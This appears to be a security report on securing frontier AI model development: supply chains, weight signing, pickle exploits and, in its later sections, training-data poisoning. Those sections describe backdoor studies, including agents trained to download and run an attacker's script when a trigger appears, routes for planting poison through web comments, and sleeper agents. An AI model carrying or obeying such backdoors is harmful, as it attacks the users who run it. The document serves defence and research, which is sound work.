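Dependency control means knowing which outside packages a program uses and checking them before use (PW.4.4). A training job may load hundreds of packages, any of which could run malicious code on the machines that hold the weights. A common precaution is to keep approved copies on an internal server, fix the exact version of each package, and block the cluster from installing anything else. Secrets management keeps passwords and access keys out of the code. Hardened build systems assemble programs on clean, controlled machines, so that an intruder on one engineer's laptop can't insert code into the finished program.

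The main difficulty is speed, because researchers may change their training code several times a day and will resent a review that delays each experiment until the next day. A developer could reasonably use strict rules for large runs and looser ones for small experiments, as long as the small experiments can't access the main weights.

Some practices also work on the weights themselves, because weights are files. Encryption, access rules and checksums don't depend on what a file contains. A scanner can look for malicious code in a model file, which is worth doing because some file formats can run hidden code as soon as a program loads the model. (PW.6.1 suggests considering safer formats.)

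The practices that fail are those that require somebody to understand a model's weights. PW.7, the practice on code review, applies to "human-readable code", which weights are not. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. PW.7.2 includes a high-priority recommendation to scan all models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, but nobody has a scan that does this reliably for a large model.

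Testing carries over to models better than code review does, because nobody reads every line of a large program either, and companies find many bugs by running the software and watching it crash. But when a program crashes, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible, change them, and explain why the crash can't happen again. After changing a model to remove a behaviour, the engineer knows only that the behaviour has stopped appearing in tests.

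### A leaked credential

Suppose a researcher writes a script that saves checkpoints to a storage folder, pastes the folder's access key into the script, and uploads the script to the company's code repository. Everyone who can read the repository can now open the folder.

Good preparation might have prevented this. If a secrets manager gives each job a temporary key when it starts, the researcher has no key to paste. If someone pastes one anyway, the monitoring in PO.5.1 should find it, ideally before the upload is complete.

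The "protect" practices limit the damage. Under least privilege, the key would open only this run's folder, not the company's other models. The key can't be write-only, because the job has to read its last checkpoint to restart after a failure. So even a well-designed key gives a thief access to one nearly finished model, unless a separate service handles restarts.

In the "produce" group, a reviewer or an automated tool could spot the key, since access keys have a recognisable format. Such tools work well whether the script trains a model or runs a payroll.

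The company responds as it would to any exposed key. It cancels the key, issues a new one, and checks the storage logs to see who used the old one. Deleting the line from the script would not be enough, because the repository keeps earlier versions. Engineers then search for other scripts with the same mistake (RV.3.3) and ask why the researcher needed a shortcut. The only new problem arises if the logs show that a stranger has downloaded a checkpoint. Cancelling the key does not disable the stolen copy, so the first two groups matter more here than for most software.

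### An unwanted behaviour found after release

Now suppose that a coding model leaves out security checks when a user mentions a tight deadline. Customers notice this a month after release.

Preparation helps less here because the developer can't list every circumstance in which the model might fail. The developer can still require the model to write secure code and decide in advance who has the authority to withdraw the model.

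The "protect" practices can rule out tampering after training as the cause of the behaviour. If checksums show that the released file is the one the developer trained, the behaviour is part of the original model, and even perfect access control would have left it in place.

Under "produce", a reviewer would not find the problem because no line of code contains it. Testing would have caught it only if a test prompt had mentioned deadlines. Even if prompts differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention a deadline, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to test, and real prompts vary in far more ways.

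Most of the work therefore falls to the "respond" group. The developer can add an instruction to every request, or have a filter check the code the model writes. Both are quick, but neither changes the weights, so a stolen copy would still have the behaviour. Fine-tuning on corrected examples changes the weights, but it may also change behaviour that was fine before, so Booth and colleagues recommend testing again after any retraining (PW.8.2). Even then, the model might write proper checks when a prompt contains the word "deadline" and still omit them when the user says the boss is waiting.

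The developer can also return to an earlier version. RV.2.2 recommends having criteria for when to do so and when to stop using a model altogether, and considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model. Rolling back requires an archived earlier version, but the supplement rates archiving (PS.3.1) as low priority, which seems too low for a model that nobody can repair directly. Rolling back also may not remove the fault, because an older model trained on much the same data may have it too.

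Finding the cause is just as hard. If the developer kept the training data, it can search for examples in which hurried programmers skip the checks. It may find thousands without knowing whether they caused the behaviour, and the surest test would be to remove them and retrain the model. Researchers have had some success in tracing behaviours to parts of a model, so this may get easier. For now, developers have no equivalent of rebuilding code to remove a whole class of flaw, as CISA advises.

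NIST seems to be moving towards continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented the proof as support for this approach (NIST, 2026). There is still little practical guidance. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists, as future work, resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

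### Patching during a training run

Ordinary software is hard to patch on a training cluster because thousands of machines are working on one calculation. A company can update its web servers a few at a time while the rest keep running, but stopping part of a cluster can stop the whole training run.

Tests by Irregular and the AI Security Institute suggest that attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws much faster. Flaws with a published fix should be the easiest to exploit, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Users will therefore have less time to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw it repairs.

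A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose a developer installs updates every P days, suppliers publish fixes at random times in between, and attackers need e days after each fix to build a working attack. The developer's wait for its next update is equally likely to be anything from 0 to P days, and only the part of the wait beyond e is dangerous. If e is less than P, the average dangerous period per flaw is:

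(P − e)² ÷ 2P days

| Developer updates every | Attack ready after 20 days | Attack ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.7 days | 14 days |
| 7 days | None | 2.6 days |
| 1 day | None | None |

These inputs are only illustrative, but with them, a monthly schedule that was tolerable against slow attackers becomes about eight times as dangerous against fast ones. If the number of flaws also doubles, total exposure rises to about 17 times its original level.

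Stopping a training run to install updates can cost less than it might seem. If the developer saves a checkpoint first and each stop takes three hours, weekly updates would take up 3 of every 168 hours, or 1.8% of the run. At GPT-4's reported training cost, that is about $1.4 million. Hardware failures also force frequent restarts, so the developer could install some updates while the cluster is already down.

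Software updates can disrupt model training. A new chip driver or deep-learning library may run more slowly, crash only when thousands of machines use it together, or round numbers slightly differently and make training unstable. Engineers therefore like to freeze the software for the length of a run, which can be months. Updating promptly also conflicts with dependency control. Waiting a week before adopting a new version gives others time to discover tampering, but if the version fixes a serious flaw, attackers also have that week to exploit it.

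Developers can patch the gateways, login systems and administrators' machines around a training cluster at once, because these take no part in the calculation. Most intruders would have to start there. Inside the cluster, engineers can remove software that the training run doesn't need, which leaves fewer flaws to patch. They can test updates on a small group of machines and install them at the next restart. If a flaw can't wait, they can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature or block the connections an attacker would need. A cluster with very few outside connections can tolerate late patches better, although this gives little protection against someone already inside.

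The draft practice on updates, PS.4, asks suppliers to test their updates and preferably let customers control when to install them. A developer in the middle of a training run needs that control, but it also makes it easy to put off every update until the run ends.

Some flaws will justify stopping a training run at once, and the middle of an expensive run is a bad time to decide which ones. A developer could decide beforehand, for example, to stop within a day for any flaw that lets outsiders take control of a machine holding weights. Booth and colleagues recommend criteria for when to stop using a finished model, but not for when to stop training one.

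## Signing and tracing data, code and weights

A developer needs to know which file is which to roll back to an earlier model or to rule out tampering as the cause of a fault. It can't tell this by reading the weights. Software companies have the same problem with compiled programs, and most of the tools they use to label and trace files also work on models.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

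A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different result. If a checkpoint's hash matches the one recorded last month, the file has not changed since, but it may already have been the wrong file then. Nesbitt (2026) makes the same point about software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*, writing that a stored hash can't show "whether they were ever the right bytes".

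A digital signature links a file's hash to a person or system. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that someone holding the private key, possibly a thief, signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show that the file is safe or up to date. *Minisign 2 is here* (Denis, 2026) points out that an old version of a program keeps its valid signature after people find flaws in it. Minisign, a small signing tool, therefore lets the signer bind a version number or date to the signature.

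Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was made. For a checkpoint, it would list the data, code and settings of the run. It usually consists of attestations, which are statements signed by a machine or build system about what software ran or how a file was made. An attestation proves which system signed the statement, so it is only as reliable as that system. Some chips can also sign statements about themselves, which matters more for protecting weights in use.

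### Tools borrowed from software

The in-toto framework records a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A checker then confirms that the output of each step is the input of the next. The files don't have to be software, so the framework fits a training pipeline well.

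SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust the system that makes a file. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the file was made. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs that record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building.

For a model, level 1 could be a note that the researcher's own script writes about the data and code it used. At level 2, the cluster would write and sign the note. At level 3, even malicious training code could not forge the note, so this is the level that matters against insiders. It is also the hardest to reach, because SLSA is designed around something like an unattended build in a fresh environment, whereas engineers may adjust a training run for months.

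Sigstore lets developers sign files without having to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore's tool signs the file and deletes the private key, and a public log records the event. The drawback is that the login becomes more valuable to a thief. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Developers of closed models would probably want a private log, since a public one could reveal when they train new models.

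The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If anyone changes a listed file, verification fails. Hashing a large model takes time, but the work can be split across processor cores. At 2 gigabytes per second, one core would need about 17 minutes to hash the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model, while a hundred cores could do it in about 10 seconds if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

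### One chain, from data to server

A developer could sign that model's whole history. A container is a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs.

| Link | Who signs it | Swap it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | Data-filtering service | A data file replaced between filtering and training |
| Training code commit | The author and a reviewer | Code changed after review |
| Container | Build service | A program built from other code, or on someone's laptop |
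| Run record | Cluster scheduler | A run with different data, settings or container |
| Checkpoint | Checkpoint service | Weights altered in storage before a restart |
| Evaluated model | Evaluation service | A different model released after the tests |
| Copy loaded on a server | Two release managers, in advance | Any file other than the approved one |

Each record includes the hashes of whatever it builds on. The server hashes the file it is about to load and looks for that hash in the release approval. An investigator can follow the approval back to the evaluation, the checkpoint, the run record, and finally the code and data.

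Signing protects stored files fairly well, but it does little for a machine that an attacker already controls. Suppose an intruder with access to storage alters a checkpoint just before a restart. The cluster hashes the file, finds that it doesn't match the signed record, and refuses to load it. To get past this check, the intruder has to steal the signing key or change the weights in the accelerators' memory before the checkpoint service signs them. In the second case, the service produces a valid signature for the altered weights.

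Fine-tuning is another training run, so it needs its own manifest and run record. Conversion needs them too, because it creates a new file with a new hash. For example, developers often shrink a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers for serving. If the evaluators tested the 16-bit file and the servers run the 8-bit one, no signature connects the test results to the model that customers use. The simplest remedy is to convert the model before testing it.

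Old signed model files are a less obvious weakness. The model from before fine-tuning and every retired release still have valid signatures, so an attacker who can't forge anything could still load the version that was never trained to refuse dangerous requests. The server must therefore check that a version is currently approved to serve users, which a company signature alone doesn't show. Denis's version numbers would help, as would approvals that expire.

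The chain also starts too late to catch some attacks. If someone poisons a web page before the crawler copies it, every later signature will still be valid. The checks are useful only if a failed check stops the job, and an engineer will be tempted to switch them off during an outage.

### Files that run code when opened

A server should check a model file's signature before opening it, because opening some model files can run a program hidden inside. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) warns that two common formats can contain arbitrary code: pickle, which the PyTorch toolkit has traditionally used, and SavedModel, which the TensorFlow toolkit uses.

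A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction fetches a function by name and another calls it. Normally the function does something harmless, such as creating an array for the weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and the loader will call it before the user runs the model.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. It begins with a header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader only copies these numbers into memory, so code hidden among them never runs. Attackers might still exploit a bug in the loader, and the format doesn't protect users who agree to run separate Python files that come with the model.

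Attackers have put malicious pickle files on public model hubs. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. A year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two that the hub's scanner had missed. Their files were deliberately broken, and the loader crashed partway through, but only after running the malicious code near the start. Developers of closed models are also exposed when a researcher downloads a public model for comparison.

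Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only weights and a short list of safe object types. Earlier versions offered this safe mode as an option, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that an attacker could bypass it in those versions and run code. Restricting a dangerous format seems to be a weaker protection than using a format that cannot store executable code.

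### The PyTorch compromise of December 2022

Another attack targeted users of PyTorch's nightly test version, which needed a package called torchtriton that the project kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The standard installer, pip, gave priority to the PyPI copy, so people who used it to install the nightly version on Linux from 25 to 30 December 2022 got the attacker's package.

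When a program loaded the fake package, the package collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected, but keys stolen from an AI developer's machine might well have opened the storage that held checkpoints.

If a developer's installation list had specified the hash of the real torchtriton, the installer would have rejected the fake package. Requiring a signature would not have been enough without a rule about who may sign a package of that name, because the attacker could have signed the fake with their own key.

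PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the old name on PyPI. Since November 2024, PyPI has let publishers attach attestations that link a package to the code repository and build process it came from. By default, the newer installer uv takes a package from the first index on the user's list that has it, so a copy on a lower-ranked index can't replace it. These changes help most with packages that people install by name. They do much less when an attacker has taken over the real publisher's account.

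### Nobody can rebuild the model to check

In software, users can avoid trusting the build service. Many projects set up their builds so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If two unconnected groups get the same hash, an attacker would have had to compromise both to tamper with the file undetected. An early draft of SLSA called for such builds at a fourth level, which version 1.0 left out.

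Large training runs usually can't pass this test. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, whole numbers just above 256 are two apart, and 257 rounds back down to 256:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Training software often adds in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors far smaller but doesn't remove them. Thousands of accelerators contribute to each sum, and the order of addition can depend on which finishes first. The resulting tiny differences grow over many training steps. A second run may produce a model that is just as good, but its weights will have a different hash, and nobody can tell from the hash whether rounding or sabotage caused the change.

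Strictly, provenance lets users confirm only that the training platform signed a claim that it trained the model by following the training script. The signature shows who produced the weights, but not whether the script yields them. Google goes further when it writes that provenance lets users confirm that a model "was trained following the specific instructions" in the script.

Cost is part of the obstacle. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) reported in *PaLM* that training of Google's 540-billion-weight model could restart from any checkpoint and repeat the following steps exactly, because both the software and the order of the data were deterministic. But the team rewound the run about 20 times when the model's error suddenly jumped, and skipped a few hundred batches of data each time. Anyone repeating the run would need a record of those decisions, the same kind of chips, and the money to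 train the model again.

A cheaper idea is to repeat only parts of the run. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer save checkpoints along the way and that a verifier retrain some of the stretches between them. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 at random. This takes 2% of the original computing power, or about $1.6 million at GPT-4's reported training cost. If someone tampered with k of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one is roughly:

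1 − (1 − k/1,000)²⁰

The chance of detection is 88% with 100 altered stretches, but only 2% with one. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer that lies about most of its training, but they would probably miss a saboteur who needs to alter only a single stretch.

Rounding also causes problems for Proof-of-Learning, which accepts small mismatches. Fang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that cheats can exploit this tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for it in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. In their method, the trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and shares its rounding decisions with the verifier. The researchers reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million weights, about 8,500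 times fewer than our trillion-weight example.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking a trainer's claims about its data partly through the model's memorization. A model briefly predicts data better just after training on it, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the trainer says it has just used. A small amount of secret extra data would be hard to detect this way, and may be enough to plant a backdoor.

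### The December 2026 cryptography warning

All these signatures depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics from older methods. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

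Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards NIST has issued. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. NIST (2026) also says it remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to speed up.

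None of these statements names the weak algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory tells operators to look for these curves but still allows a larger curve, P-384, and an older method, RSA, as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the advisory might allow them even without any new attack.

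The answer matters for model signing because Sigstore's main signing tool has long used P-256 by default. If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough resources could work out a private key from the public one and sign an altered model as the developer. Sigstore's ten-minute keys would be poor targets, but the attacker could attack the long-lived keys used to certify them.

Days earlier, Anthropic had also raised concerns about ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, by publishing a new attack on lattices, the mathematics behind it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to that work, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the two are unrelated. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more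 computation than the best earlier attacks on the standards. The group still advises combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method.

Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that the research organisation MITRE found post-quantum key exchange already shipping but post-quantum signatures lagging. Denis says there is no drop-in replacement for Ed25519, partly because most of the new schemes have large keys or signatures. Signature size matters little for models, because even the largest ML-DSA signature is under 5 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a 2-terabyte model.

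Retiring the old keys is harder. Valsorda notes that authentication becomes secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A server that accepts either an old or a new signature is only as secure as the old signature, so it should require both during the changeover. Some old keys may also be impossible to replace. The NSA warns that devices may never be able to change the algorithms that check their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. A developer that buys accelerators now might have to replace them in a few years.

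Developers can fall back on hashes. The algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for are all public-key methods, not hash functions. A developer could keep a list of approved hashes on a well-protected machine and have its own servers check each model against that list. This would not help outsiders, who need some way to know that the list is genuine.

If someone breaks today's signature schemes, checks that servers have already made correctly will remain valid, but any old signature verified afterwards will be in doubt. Developers should re-sign archived checkpoints with a post-quantum method while they can still trust the old signatures. Encrypted data is harder to protect, because an attacker can copy it now and decrypt it once the encryption is broken. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, and a spy could record a checkpoint travelling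 between two data centres in the same way.

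## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour

A signed dataset manifest shows that the data has not changed since it was signed, but the data may already have been harmful. People who poison training data often want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor.

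### Bad data, faulty chips and swapped files

Accidental bad data, such as spam or garbled text, mostly makes a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this effect by corrupting a random share of the training data and testing how well the model still predicts clean text. Developers already track that kind of score, so they may notice the damage, but a good backdoor does not change the score.

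A hash check doesn't detect poisoned weights, because they are the genuine output of the training run and every hash matches. A hash check does catch it when someone swaps the weight file after training.

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, its 2024 model, to such faults. If nobody notices the error, the cluster may save and sign a damaged checkpoint. Engineers can look for these faults by running the same calculation on two machines and comparing the answers. This comparison doesn't detect poisoned training data, because two working machines will get the same result from the same data.

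### When data acts like code

The whole purpose of a training program is to change the model's behaviour in response to data, so there is no bug to fix when data does this. Security engineers usually treat data as inert and code as active. They know of exceptions, such as a document that exploits a bug in the program that opens it, but in those cases they can fix the bug.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes poisoning from malicious code hidden in a model file, which malware scanners can look for. A poisoned model contains no such code, but has learned to do something harmful when its input contains the trigger. Developers cannot simply block the trigger, because it may be an ordinary paragraph of English.

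### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. A trillion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight would use 20 trillion tokens, and an attacker would struggle to write even 0.1% of that.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

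At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The pattern was similar when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

If 250 documents were also enough for our trillion-weight model, about one token in 48 million would be poisoned. But that model is 77 times larger than any in the study, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the long first phase of training, survive realistic fine-tuning. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

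### From gibberish to running commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it, which is especially useful to an attacker because they can change the script at any time. All the poison was in the pretraining data, and the later training was clean.

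One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the training data. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
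|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measured per attempt rather than per prompt, the largest model ran the command about half the time when the file path was present. It almost never did so without a trigger, and its scores on general benchmarks matched those of a clean model. These figures are averages over three training runs that varied widely. At 1.7 billion weights, the success rate with the file path ranged from 24% to 84%.

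The wording of the poison mattered more than its resemblance to a real attack. With the largest model and the file path, fake conversations in which an assistant ran the command succeeded only 3.2% of the time, while ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact succeeded 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a conversational habit but doesn't correct a false belief. Fine-tuning even raised the backdoor's success rate, from 30% after pretraining to 92% once the model had learned the chat format, so a developer that tests only the pretrained model could easily miss it.

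The 250 documents that worked in the gibberish experiment do not seem to be enough for this behaviour, at least in small models. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many. Every run with 250 documents failed completely. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts that contained the rare string, but this result came from a single training run. Larger models were more vulnerable, and nobody knows how few documents would be enough to poison a frontier model.

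### Getting poison into the training data

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's crawler and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of websites. They replaced real comments in saved web pages, to avoid harming live sites, and ran the pages through a public data pipeline. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

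0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 documents in would take nearly 400 million pages. Even 190,000 may be too low, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also planted brand preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. In the largest model, poisoning raised the preference for the chosen brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Unlike the agent backdoor, this effect faded more in larger models. Whether poisoning survives seems to depend heavily on what the attacker plants.

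### Choosing and screening data

The simplest defence is to take data from sources that strangers can't edit. This excludes image datasets that are only lists of web links, because an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves. Researchers estimated that poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, with 400 million images, would cost about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). If the dataset's creators recorded a hash of each image when they made the list, users could detect the swap. The defence also excludes Wikipedia. It is better moderated than most sites, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens.

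Developers can also remove comments before training, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new user text as suspicious. These measures lose some useful data. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

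*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires a staging area for outside data, physically separated from internal systems. Software screens the data there, quarantines anything suspicious and lets the rest through. People review the quarantined data, or a sample of it. The developer also records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can screen old data again when detectors improve.

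A staging area is useful only if the detector works, and the standard describes detection as "an open research problem" and the best available measures as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The two surveys it cites are from 2018, before modern chat models, but newer evidence also suggests that detection is difficult. Malware scanners can look for known code or suspicious actions, whereas the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was plain technical prose. Filtering out unnatural writing may even backfire. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that poisoned text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so such a filter would keep the poison and discard real people's comments. That test covered text that agents look up while working, but the same problem could arise in training data.

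Screening at this scale also favours the attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and 10,000 reach the screen, it has to catch more than 97.5% of them. A stricter screen raises more false alarms. Suppose our model trains on 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each and the screen wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewing those 20 million harmless documents at a minute each would take roughly 170 years of full-time work. Reviewing only a sample of the flagged documents takes much less time, but reviewers never see the poison that the screen failed to flag.

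### Protecting the filters

An attacker who can edit the training-data filter could change one line to let through a chosen website or remove the examples that teach a model to refuse. Filter code and settings therefore need the same review, signing and access rules as training code. Publishing a filter also helps attackers, because they can test their text against it before posting. Keeping the settings private conflicts with the principle of open design, although a developer could publish its general method and keep the exact thresholds secret.

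Many filters are themselves models, and one trained on the same web data could learn the same backdoor. A filter could also follow an instruction hidden in a document it is supposed to judge. Developers could regularly add known poisoned documents to the staging area and check that the filter still catches them. This would expose a broken filter, but not one that misses only the attacker's documents.

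### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a particular year in the prompt. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. For a while this result was the main reason to think that a poisoned model might be impossible to repair.

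Detection has since improved. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, features of internal activity separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour.

Microsoft's scanner can detect a backdoor without being given the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. Given only the special markers that frame a chat, such a model may repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether fragments of this text act like a trigger, drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its answer unusually predictable. Approximate triggers often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner can succeed without finding the exact phrase.

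Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, which a developer checking its own model already has. A more serious limitation is that it works less well when the backdoor's response varies, as it would if a coding model inserted a different flaw into each program.

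*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that search for a trigger by optimizing the prompt never found it, and instead found general-purpose ways to break the model's rules. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates.

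Testing each of 24,000 tokens as a possible trigger, with 150 prompts per token, takes 3.6 million answers. Testing every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion. Approximate triggers would shorten the search, but a list of words is little use when the trigger is a topic or a style of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find phrases related to the trigger. On a sleeper agent with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use such phrases as a starting point.

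Because no test finds every backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Blocking downloads from unknown servers will stop their attack whatever the trigger is, but it won't prevent a model from giving subtly bad advice or writing code with a hidden flaw.

### Does integrity deserve as much as secrecy?

RAND's study of weight theft left out integrity, while Thiergart and colleagues list it as an objective alongside confidentiality. One argument for spending as much on integrity as on confidentiality is that a thief gets a copy of the model, but a successful poisoner influences the original, which customers trust with their computers and the developer may trust with its own research. Confidentiality can also depend on integrity, because a backdoored agent working near the weights could help steal them.

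However, a thief can use the whole model for any purpose, while a poisoner usually gets one behaviour that depends on a trigger appearing. A developer can withdraw a model after discovering a backdoor but can never recall stolen weights. Theft also has better-documented precedents. RAND could cite real leaks, whereas researchers planted the backdoors described here in their own models. Money spent on access controls buys protection that engineers understand, while a larger screening team may still miss most of a skilled attacker's poisoned data.

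Equal budgets for protecting integrity and preventing theft would be hard to define, because much of the spending serves both aims. Access rules and two-person approval stop an insider from altering a dataset as well as from copying a checkpoint. The costs specific to integrity are mainly data screening, backdoor tests and keeping the training data for later investigation.

The case for spending as much on integrity as on securing the weights is therefore weak for now, but there is also little reason to put off integrity work until the weights are secure. A developer can take some useful measures cheaply, such as archiving its training data, limiting what its agents may run, and guarding its fine-tuning examples as strictly as its weights. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check closely, and Souly and colleagues warn that the outside contractors who often supply them could be infiltrated.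 Beyond these measures, research on detection looks like a better investment than more reviewers, because reviewers need a detector to know where to look.

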